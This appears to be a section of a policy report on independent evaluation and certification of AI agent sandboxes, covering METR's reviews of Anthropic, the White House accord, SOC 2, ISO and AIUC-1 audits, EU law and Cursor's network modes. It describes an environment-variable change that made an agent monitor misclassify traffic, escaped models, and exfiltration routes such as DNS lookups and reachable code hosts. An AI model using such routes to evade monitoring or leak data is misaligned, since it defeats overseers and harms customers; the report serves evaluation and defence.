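### What an evaluator needs to see

The most detailed recent proposal on access is about AI developers' internal safeguards, but much of it applies to agent runtimes. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access similar to that of its own risk staff. Food inspectors and bank examiners already work on site. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who test a model only from outside cannot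 judge the monitoring, permissions and sandboxes around it.

In an assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, one employee of METR, the evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside tester who lacks such knowledge of a hosted runtime could miss a similar flaw in its network filter.

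METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary, even for one evaluator.

| Assessment | What the evaluators could use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, March | The unredacted report, other non-public material and answers to more than two dozen questions | They relied on what Anthropic gave them |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, March | The system itself | One person, three weeks and part of the system |
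| OpenAI's escaped models, July and August, with Redwood Research | Six days on site and transcripts of the agents' behaviour | They could not query the model involved or get infrastructure data directly |
| Anthropic's August risk report, section on misalignment, October | The internal version of the report | Nothing beyond the report, and Anthropic could veto publication |
| The same report, section on automated research, November | A private version and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

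The first of these is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and Charnock and colleagues describe the next two.

People who see only the public evidence can overestimate how well a developer monitors its models. In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

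Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of a monitoring failure can help someone repeat it. But the effect on readers is the same whatever the reason, and it is hard to correct because they can't tell whether the missing passages would be reassuring or alarming.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during its pre-publication check. But even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because the public sees only the reviews that developers don't block. If ten developers commission reviews and the four with bad results block them, readers will find six favourable reviews and no sign of the others.

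The terms have since improved. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of the risk analysis. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, and was free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

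That is some evidence that METR will publish a finding its host may not like. But in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

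The last objection seems the strongest. Bank examiners have the legal power to demand records, while an invited evaluator can only report that the developer refused. Social ties matter less when someone else can repeat the evaluation, and tests of agent runtimes are relatively easy to repeat. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies seldom make claims about loss-of-control risk in a form that anyone could cleanly verify, and that the methods for measuring that risk are unsettled. The storage-only claim is much easier to check. If a friendly evaluator reported that a sandbox sends no lookups to outside servers, a hostile one could test that in an afternoon.

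Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators anything they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, which the developer should explain to them. Evaluators should keep editorial control over a detailed public report, published at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

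Besides the source code, an evaluator of version 4.2 should ask for the build system, the settings on the machines that serve customers, past incident reports and a chance to speak to engineers without a manager present. If the developer refuses any of these, the certificate should list the refusal, because a buyer may reasonably treat it as a defeater (a reason to doubt the security claim).

### Why developers limit access

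Developers have reason to be cautious about on-site evaluators, who may see or overhear unrelated trade secrets and might later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, logged access, separate rooms and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a rival. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States already face a one-year restriction on paid work from the banks they supervised. A developer's ordinary employees can often move straight to a competitor, so an evaluator under such restrictions may pose less risk than they do.

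Developers also worry that commissioning a thorough evaluation might create evidence for a future lawsuit. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its security consultant's report on a data breach, and a runtime evaluation might be treated the same way. As long as evaluation is voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing it. This is another source of adverse selection, because it discourages the developers whom buyers would most like to see apply.

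Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses as a possible remedy. These would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Developers would be more willing to start an evaluation, but they could still suppress unfavorable findings, as they could with a veto. A reasonable compromise would be for the certification body to announce when each evaluation begins and whether it ends early, so that buyers would know if a developer had withdrawn.

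The third reason is the staff time an evaluation takes. The developer's engineers have to set up accounts, answer questions and escort visitors. The burden is probably heavier for evaluators, because few organisations are qualified to do the work. A small runtime developer might have only two or three engineers who understand the network filter, and a month of questions could delay fixes that customers need. Standard contracts, a single point of contact and good records would reduce the burden. A developer who keeps the traceability table up to date can answer many questions by handing it over.

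Runtime developers have a further reason to withhold findings, because a list of unfixed escapes is useful to attackers. This justifies delaying publication of the technical details, but not hiding the existence of a serious flaw from customers who could switch the affected feature off in the meantime.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies that calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Internal teams are to deal with the risks they find, and an independent board committee is to oversee the response.

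Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could comply with either a thorough examination or a narrow one by a firm that helped design the controls. Desai would like minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work.

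Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may assess AI companies would probably bring it business and keep out some competitors. The criticism is still a good one, because a loose definition of independence makes it easier to do what the trust seals did, and customers would have trouble telling the two kinds of assessment apart.

The proposed remedy may not be enough. Gujarat's auditors already had minimum qualifications, limits on repeat business and the threat of disqualification, yet 29% of the readings were false passes. None of Desai's proposals would change who chooses the assessor or who pays. Illinois's new law, SB 315, has a similar gap. It will require large AI developers to "retain" a third party for an independent audit every year, so a developer can choose one it expects to be lenient. Either arrangement would be stronger if someone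 other than the company being assessed picked the assessor, or at least repeated a random sample of the work.

The accord also concerns large AI companies' safeguards as a whole. Runtime developers outside that group have made no commitment under it, and a company that has made one could pass a general assessment without anyone testing the storage-only claim.

### What a false claim can cost

The developer's calculation also depends on the penalties for a false claim. Several areas of law can apply to a false isolation claim, and they differ in what must be proved. The table gives the usual position in the United States.

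| Route | What has to be true | What the developer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection law | The claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, whether or not the developer meant to | A binding order to stop, and in some cases refunds or fines |
| False claims in government contracts | The developer knew that the claim was false, or was reckless about it, and the government paid because of it | Up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim |
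| Securities law | The developer misled investors about something important, knowingly or recklessly | Damages to investors and fines |
| Insurance | The developer or its customer gave an insurer wrong information that affected the policy | The cover itself, possibly after an attack |
| Contract and negligence | The false claim caused a customer's loss | Compensation, which the contract often limits |

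Consumer-protection law is the easiest to apply to an honest mistake, because nobody has to prove intent. But it can be slow. Edelman recounts that TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet in 2004 after users complained, and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, violating its own privacy policy. The company's certificate did not protect it from the law, but the finding came only after the data had been sold.

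Government contracts carry a heavier penalty, up to triple the government's loss, but even that can be too small to deter overstatement. If the government paid $2 million because of a false claim and the whole sum counts as its loss, the developer would owe up to $6 million. Leaving aside the additional penalties for each claim, overstating would still be profitable on average if the chance of exposure was below a third. The reward for reporting fraud may matter more, since employees who do so can receive a share of what the government recovers, often between 15% and 30%. The engineers who built the network filter know whether lookups are open, so no outside test is needed if one of them reports it.

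Securities law matters most for developers that sell shares, and only if the claim is important to the company's value. One feature of one product is seldom that important to a large cloud provider, but it might be the main thing investors are buying in a start-up whose only product is a sandbox.

Insurers could have the most useful influence, because they lose money when a security claim is false and so have a reason to check it before anything goes wrong. A laboratory hired by an insurer is like a rating agency paid by investors. Insurers could also charge less to cover runtimes that pass surprise tests, which would reward developers for having a sound runtime as well as a certificate. This works only if insurers know what to test, and a questionnaire that covers only whether the agent runs in a sandbox would not help much.

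Precise claims make all these routes easier to use. A customer who sues over "enterprise-grade isolation" first has to establish what the phrase means, while a published security target leaves little to dispute. This gives a vendor's cautious lawyer a reason to recommend the vaguer phrase. Buyers can counter this by writing the full storage-only claim into the contract, including the version and settings it covers, and by refusing a cap on damages that is low enough to make the promise worthless.

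Certifiers have often faced no consequences for wrong certifications. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman suggests that a certifier should be liable if it fails to take reasonable care, or at least have to publish the complaints it receives. Certifiers might then charge more and reject more applicants, which would be hard on small developers. But a certifier that is paid for every approval and pays nothing for a wrong one has much the same incentive to approve an overstated claim as the developer has to make it.

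## Reading the certificates now offered for AI agents

Vendors of AI agents often display several certificates together, and most of them have little to do with isolation. A buyer who wants to know whether sandboxed code can reach an outside server has to work out what somebody checked before issuing each one. Seven questions usually settle it:

1. Which claim did the evaluators confirm? "This company manages security well" and "this sandbox sends no name lookups" need different evidence.
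2. Which version and configuration did they examine?
3. What did they exclude?
4. What did they read? It could be policies, settings or source code.
5. What did they test? They may have tried to get data out, or only checked a sample of records.
6. Who did the work, and who chose and accredited them?
7. Until when does the result hold?

Most of the answers are in the report that supports the certificate, and vendors tend to release that report only on request. If a vendor won't supply it, the buyer should assume that nobody examined the sandbox.

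The table applies the questions to the certificates a buyer of an agent product is most likely to see, and to a Common Criteria certificate for comparison.

| Question | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which claim? | The company's controls suit the criteria (Type I) and also worked over a period (Type II) | The company runs a sound system for managing information security | The company runs a sound system for managing AI | An agent meets the scheme's requirements | A product meets its security target |
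| Which version and configuration? | A service, seldom a version | None, only sites and activities | None, only AI activities and roles | The agent and set-up agreed at scoping | An exact version and configuration |
| What was excluded? | Often suppliers' controls and those left to customers | Activities outside the scope and controls ruled inapplicable | The same | Agents and tools the vendor left out | Everything assigned to the environment |
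| What did they read? | Policies, settings and records | Policies, risk assessments and records | The same, plus model documents and impact assessments | Policies, code, settings and logs | Design and guides, plus some source code from EAL4 |
| What did they test? | Type I: nothing over time. Type II: samples of each control | Samples of whether staff follow the system | The same | The agent's responses to adversarial scenarios | Security functions, and attacks on them |
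| Who did it? | An accounting firm the company hires | An accredited certification body | An accredited certification body | AIUC, and an auditor that AIUC accredits | An accredited laboratory, reviewed by a national scheme |
| Until when? | Type I: one date. Type II: a past period | Three years, with yearly checks | Three years, with yearly checks | A year, with quarterly tests | Typically five years, for that version |
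| Does anyone test isolation? | Only if the company lists it as a control, and often just by inspecting settings | No, though auditors may check that a control exists | No | Partly, through what the agent does | Yes, if the security target claims it |

### SOC 2 and the ISO standards

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls of a company that provides services to others, so it is not strictly a certificate. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, publishes the criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes them as a framework for assessing controls over organisations' information systems. The company being assessed describes its own system and lists the controls it believes meet the criteria.

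Suppose the developer of version 4.2 lists the control "The network filter restricts outgoing connections from the sandbox." For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether that control was suitably designed and in place on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks whether it operated over a period, often six or twelve months, and so can catch a control that the company switched off partway through.

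The auditor works from samples, though. If one weekly release in a year left name lookups open, an auditor who sampled five of the 52 release records would have about a 10% chance of picking the record for that release. Even then, the record might show only that a manager had approved the release.

SOC 2 allows an auditor to send a DNS lookup out of the sandbox and record whether it arrives. A Type II report describes the test for each control, so a buyer can see whether the auditor did this. If the test is described as "Inspected the configuration of the network filter," the auditor read a setting, and AWS's Sandbox mode would have passed that test while lookups were leaving it.

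A company that hosts an agent runtime can leave its suppliers' controls out of the report, which may exclude the cloud provider's virtual machines. It can also list controls that customers must apply themselves. If choosing the restricted network mode is on that list, the auditor may have issued a clean opinion on a service whose sandboxes allow unrestricted network access by default.

The criteria may soon change. An AICPA working group is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

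ISO/IEC 27001 is less directly about the product. Its auditors examine how a company identifies security risks, chooses controls and corrects mistakes. The statement of applicability lists the controls the company has adopted and its reasons for omitting others, and a buyer should ask for it along with the certificate. If the list includes network separation, the auditor may have confirmed it only for the company's office network.

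ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. Tamura, in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, describes it as a framework for helping organisations govern their AI systems responsibly and ethically. Vaidya (2026) writes in *The Compliance Atlas* that the audit has the same stages as one for ISO/IEC 27001, but auditors also read model documentation and AI impact assessments. The standard dates from December 2023, and Vaidya thinks auditors are still working out what evidence to ask for. A company could meet the standard in full with an agent that has no sandbox, if it had assessed and accepted the risk.

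### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closer to the storage-only claim. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. Fini's *What is the AIUC-1 standard* explains that AIUC-1 certifies the agent as a product, whereas SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover the agent indirectly, through the organisation that builds it.

The January 2026 version had 49 requirements in six areas, from data and privacy to effects on society. The table covers the five most relevant to isolation, as summarised in LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*.

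| Requirement | What the vendor must do | Relevance to the storage-only claim |
|---|---|---|
| A005 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another | Covers other tenants, but not outside servers |
| B006 | Limit the agent's access and actions to its context and objectives | A network filter would help to meet it, but so would limits on the agent's tools |
| B008 | Protect the environment where the model is deployed with encryption and access controls | Mostly about who can get in, rather than what code can send out |
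| D003 | Stop tool calls from taking unauthorised actions or reaching restricted information | Generated code can evade checks at the tool call |
| D004 | Have a third party test tool calls at least every three months | The only one of the five that calls for a test |

None of the five summaries mentions a sandbox, outgoing traffic or name lookups. A vendor could meet B006 with or without a network filter. AIUC revises the standard every quarter and has added requirements for coding agents, so a buyer should read the version that applied to the certificate.

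LatticeFlow's summary lists five kinds of outside test to be run every three months. Four cover what the model writes: harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, other risks that the vendor or its customers define, and invented facts. The fifth covers tool calls.

Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, makes the strongest case for it. Sensiba calls it the most technically grounded certification available for AI agents, and the only one that requires an accredited auditor to review production code, settings and logs before the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Sensiba earns money from these audits, but its point about evidence is good, because an auditor who reads the network filter's code may notice that the filter ignores lookups. ISO auditors don't have to check for this. The buyer needs to find out whether the auditor read that code or some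 other part of the product.

The prompts are less useful for testing an isolation claim than you would expect from their number, because they can measure the model's refusals rather than the runtime's isolation, as in the tests of OpenClaw. A vendor could pass its quarterly test just by switching to a more cautious model.

According to Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited, AIUC does the technical evaluation and issues the certificate, while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report. BSI, the British standards and certification company, audits operational controls for the scheme. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. The process begins with choosing which agents to assess and typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. AIUC's own team helps the vendor look for gaps before AIUC issues the certificate. International rules bar accredited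 certification bodies from advising clients on the management systems they certify, because they would then be judging their own advice.

The word "accredited" can mislead here. BSI's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 comes from three outside bodies, one each in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, whereas accreditation for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC itself.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises three concerns about how the certification is structured. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. His most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He compares this to the credit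 rating agencies that were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is a better safeguard than most certifiers have, but AIUC bears no insured loss when a certified vendor doesn't buy its insurance, or when nobody makes a claim because a leak went unnoticed. A buyer can ask whether the vendor is insured, for how much, and whether the policy covers data that leaves the sandbox.

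Zeltser still regards an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society.

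Two established organisations have given the scheme some credibility. One, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026), added AIUC-1 to its public registry of security assessments in June 2026. Buyers can now check there that a certificate exists instead of relying on the vendor's badge. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), the entry for a sales-coaching product, describes AIUC-1 as verifying "a specific AI system or product".

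In October, the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. SOC 2 examines the company's controls, and AIUC-1 adds quarterly tests of the agent. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a guide for accountants, presents it as an aid for choosing AI tools.

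The pairing makes sense because a company with careful staff can ship an unsafe agent, and one with careless staff can ship a safe agent. But the two assessments can still leave the storage-only claim untested. The accountant may read the filter's settings and AIUC may test whether the agent obeys a malicious prompt, without anyone running a program in the sandbox and recording what gets out.

### What European law will require

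All these certificates are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require outside assessment of some of the software that isolation depends on. The Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device. Developers may assess most of these products themselves, but the Act has stricter rules for categories it calls important. Hypervisors and container runtime systems, like firewalls, are in the stricter of the two classes of important products.

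A developer in that class has three options. An approved assessment body can examine the product's design and documentation, a route called EU-type examination. The body can instead approve and monitor the developer's quality system, which is closer to an ISO audit than to a product evaluation. Where a suitable scheme exists, the developer can also use a European cybersecurity certificate at level "substantial" or higher. A buyer can recognise the quality-system route because the assessment body's identification number has to follow the CE mark. The developer's declaration of conformity also has to describe the procedure used.

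As an exception, open-source developers may assess an important product themselves if they publish its technical documentation. This is a reasonable exchange for buyers who can understand the documentation, but it does little to help anyone else. The Act largely excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Whether an agent runtime is an important product depends on its core function. A microVM sandbox sold for other developers to build on would probably need an outside assessment. A complete agent runtime containing the same sandbox probably would not, because under the Act, including an important component does not by itself make the whole product important. Version 4.2 would most likely count as a complete runtime, even though its storage-only claim depends on a virtual machine monitor and a network filter. Some cases in between will be disputed, such as a product marketed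 mainly as a "secure sandbox for agents".

The Act mostly excludes purely hosted services, which would include AWS's code interpreter. The main exception is remote processing that a product's developer provides and that the product needs for one of its functions. So if a desktop coding agent sends tasks to its developer's own cloud, the Act could cover that cloud service. Cloud providers have separate security duties under another EU law, NIS2, but these apply to the organisation and don't require anyone to assess each sandbox.

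Under the Act as adopted, developers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties, including the assessments, start on 11 December 2027. One of those duties is to ship products in a secure default configuration, which would be hard to reconcile with a sandbox that is off by default.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies to write detailed standards for each important category, with a deadline of October 2026 for most of them. A product that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply, but only after the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Hypervisors and container runtimes still need an outside assessment even if they follow the standard. The standard's content will still matter a good deal, because the Act's own requirements are general and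 do not mention name lookups.

The United States has no equivalent law for these products, but its standards agency, NIST, is adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI agents. Vaughan (2026), in *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, expects separate additions for single agents and groups of agents between late 2026 and 2027. For coding agents, he interprets the existing rule on least privilege as requiring limits on access to files, networks and tools.

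That would give auditors something much closer to an isolation requirement than most current schemes do. As an example of meeting it, Vaughan gives a settings file for OpenAI's Codex that turns off network access. An auditor who accepted that file as evidence would not notice if the runtime ignored it.

### Checkbox certification and its defence

Checkbox certification confirms that listed controls exist on paper but doesn't test whether they work. Critics object that it rewards good paperwork. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The criticism is stronger than usual for isolation, because the AWS and Anthropic failures both involved a restriction that looked correct on paper.

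The first argument for these certificates is that a common audit replaces much of the work of answering customers' separate security questionnaires. If 200 customers each send a small vendor a questionnaire that takes ten hours to answer, the vendor spends 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. The customers also can't easily compare the answers with another vendor's. An audit also gives a vendor that has never thought about access rights or incident response a list of things to fix.

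These audits also cover what a probe cannot test. An administrator who can quietly open the network threatens the storage-only claim as much as a bug in the filter does. A SOC 2 auditor will ask who has that power, whether former employees have lost it, and whether anyone reviews the changes. When IBM's testers attacked a commercial agent, its monitoring failed to flag them. A decent controls audit should find that kind of weakness.

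So a modest baseline is worth having for what it covers, but it is less certain to be better than nothing, because buyers who see a certificate may stop checking for themselves. Suppose each of 100 customers has a 5% chance of testing the sandbox for open lookups. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tests it is 99%. If a certificate persuades 90 of them not to test, the chance falls to 40%. The certificate would then have made an open channel more likely to stay open, even if every statement in it was true.

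Testing time is also a poor reason to leave isolation out of a baseline. The storage-only probes for version 4.2 take two hours to run, and a single lookup takes seconds. AIUC-1 would suit such tests, since AIUC already examines each agent and updates its requirements every quarter. A scheme could publish the same set of probes for every agent that runs code, which would keep testing quick and results comparable, as defenders of a baseline want.

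According to CFO Dive, KPMG, which has an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its own agents, advises testing agents in proportion to their purpose, authority and access. An agent that runs code beside a customer's files needs an isolation test, but one that only drafts text for a person to read probably doesn't.

### Reading Cursor's trust page

Cursor sells a coding agent that can run on a programmer's computer or, as a Cloud Agent, in a virtual machine on Cursor's servers. Cursor's *Security* page lists certificates for AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and a SOC 2 Type II report. ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' online policies, detected the first three on the page on 27 August. The previous version had listed only SOC 2.

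The page gives no scope, version or expiry date for any of the four. A reader can answer almost none of the seven questions from the page alone, but Cursor provides the certificates and reports on request.

*Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, a post by Moras on the company's website, gives more detail about AIUC-1. Schellman reviewed the documented controls. Testers put the desktop and cloud agents through several thousand scenarios in two rounds, using "a representative enterprise configuration", and Cursor passed. The scenarios covered insecure code, unsafe commands and deleted data, among other risks. They tested both the model's own safeguards and the checks that Cursor applies to an agent's actions. Moras does not say whether the testers tried to get data past the network restrictions, or which network mode they used.

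The technical documentation is much more useful for the storage-only claim. Cursor's *Security overview* explains that each Cloud Agent runs in its own Firecracker microVM, in an AWS account separate from Cursor's other production systems. As with AWS's interpreter, this is good evidence about escape to the host but not about the network.

Cursor's *Secrets & Network* describes three network modes. By default, a Cloud Agent can reach the whole internet, and it runs terminal commands without asking. A customer can restrict the agent's network access to Cursor's default domains plus an approved list, or to the approved list only. A user can override the team's default unless an administrator on the Enterprise plan locks the setting.

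Even if a buyer chooses the strictest mode and approves only the address of its own storage bucket, the storage-only claim is false. Cursor states that a small set of domains stays reachable in this mode so that the agents can function, including its own services and source code hosts. A hostile program that can reach such a host may be able to upload the customer's files to a stranger's repository there, unless another control prevents it. The documentation also doesn't explain how name lookups are handled.

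One sentence in the security overview is therefore too broad. It recommends the network restrictions "so a compromised agent has nowhere to send data", but the other page lists places that remain open. Cursor deserves some credit for listing them and for warning customers not to approve a whole region of Amazon's storage service, which would expose every bucket in it. A buyer can reach a firm conclusion only because the documentation is this specific.

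The conclusion applies to Cloud Agents. On a programmer's computer, Cursor blocks network access from the sandbox by default, although some commands run outside the sandbox once the user approves them. Defaults also differ between vendors. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex's cloud tasks have internet access while setup scripts run, but not afterward unless the customer enables it.

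A buyer can conclude from what Cursor has published that an outside firm audited Cursor's controls, that its agents passed AIUC-1's scenarios in one configuration, and that each Cloud Agent has its own virtual machine. The published material doesn't show that anyone tested the network restrictions. Cursor doesn't make the storage-only claim, and its documentation rules it out in all three modes.

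Some customers might still accept a narrower claim, for example that code can exchange data only with their bucket, Cursor's services and the source-code hosts. Before relying on that claim, a buyer should ask Cursor to list every domain that stays open, explain how it handles lookups, and state which network mode was used in the AIUC-1 tests.
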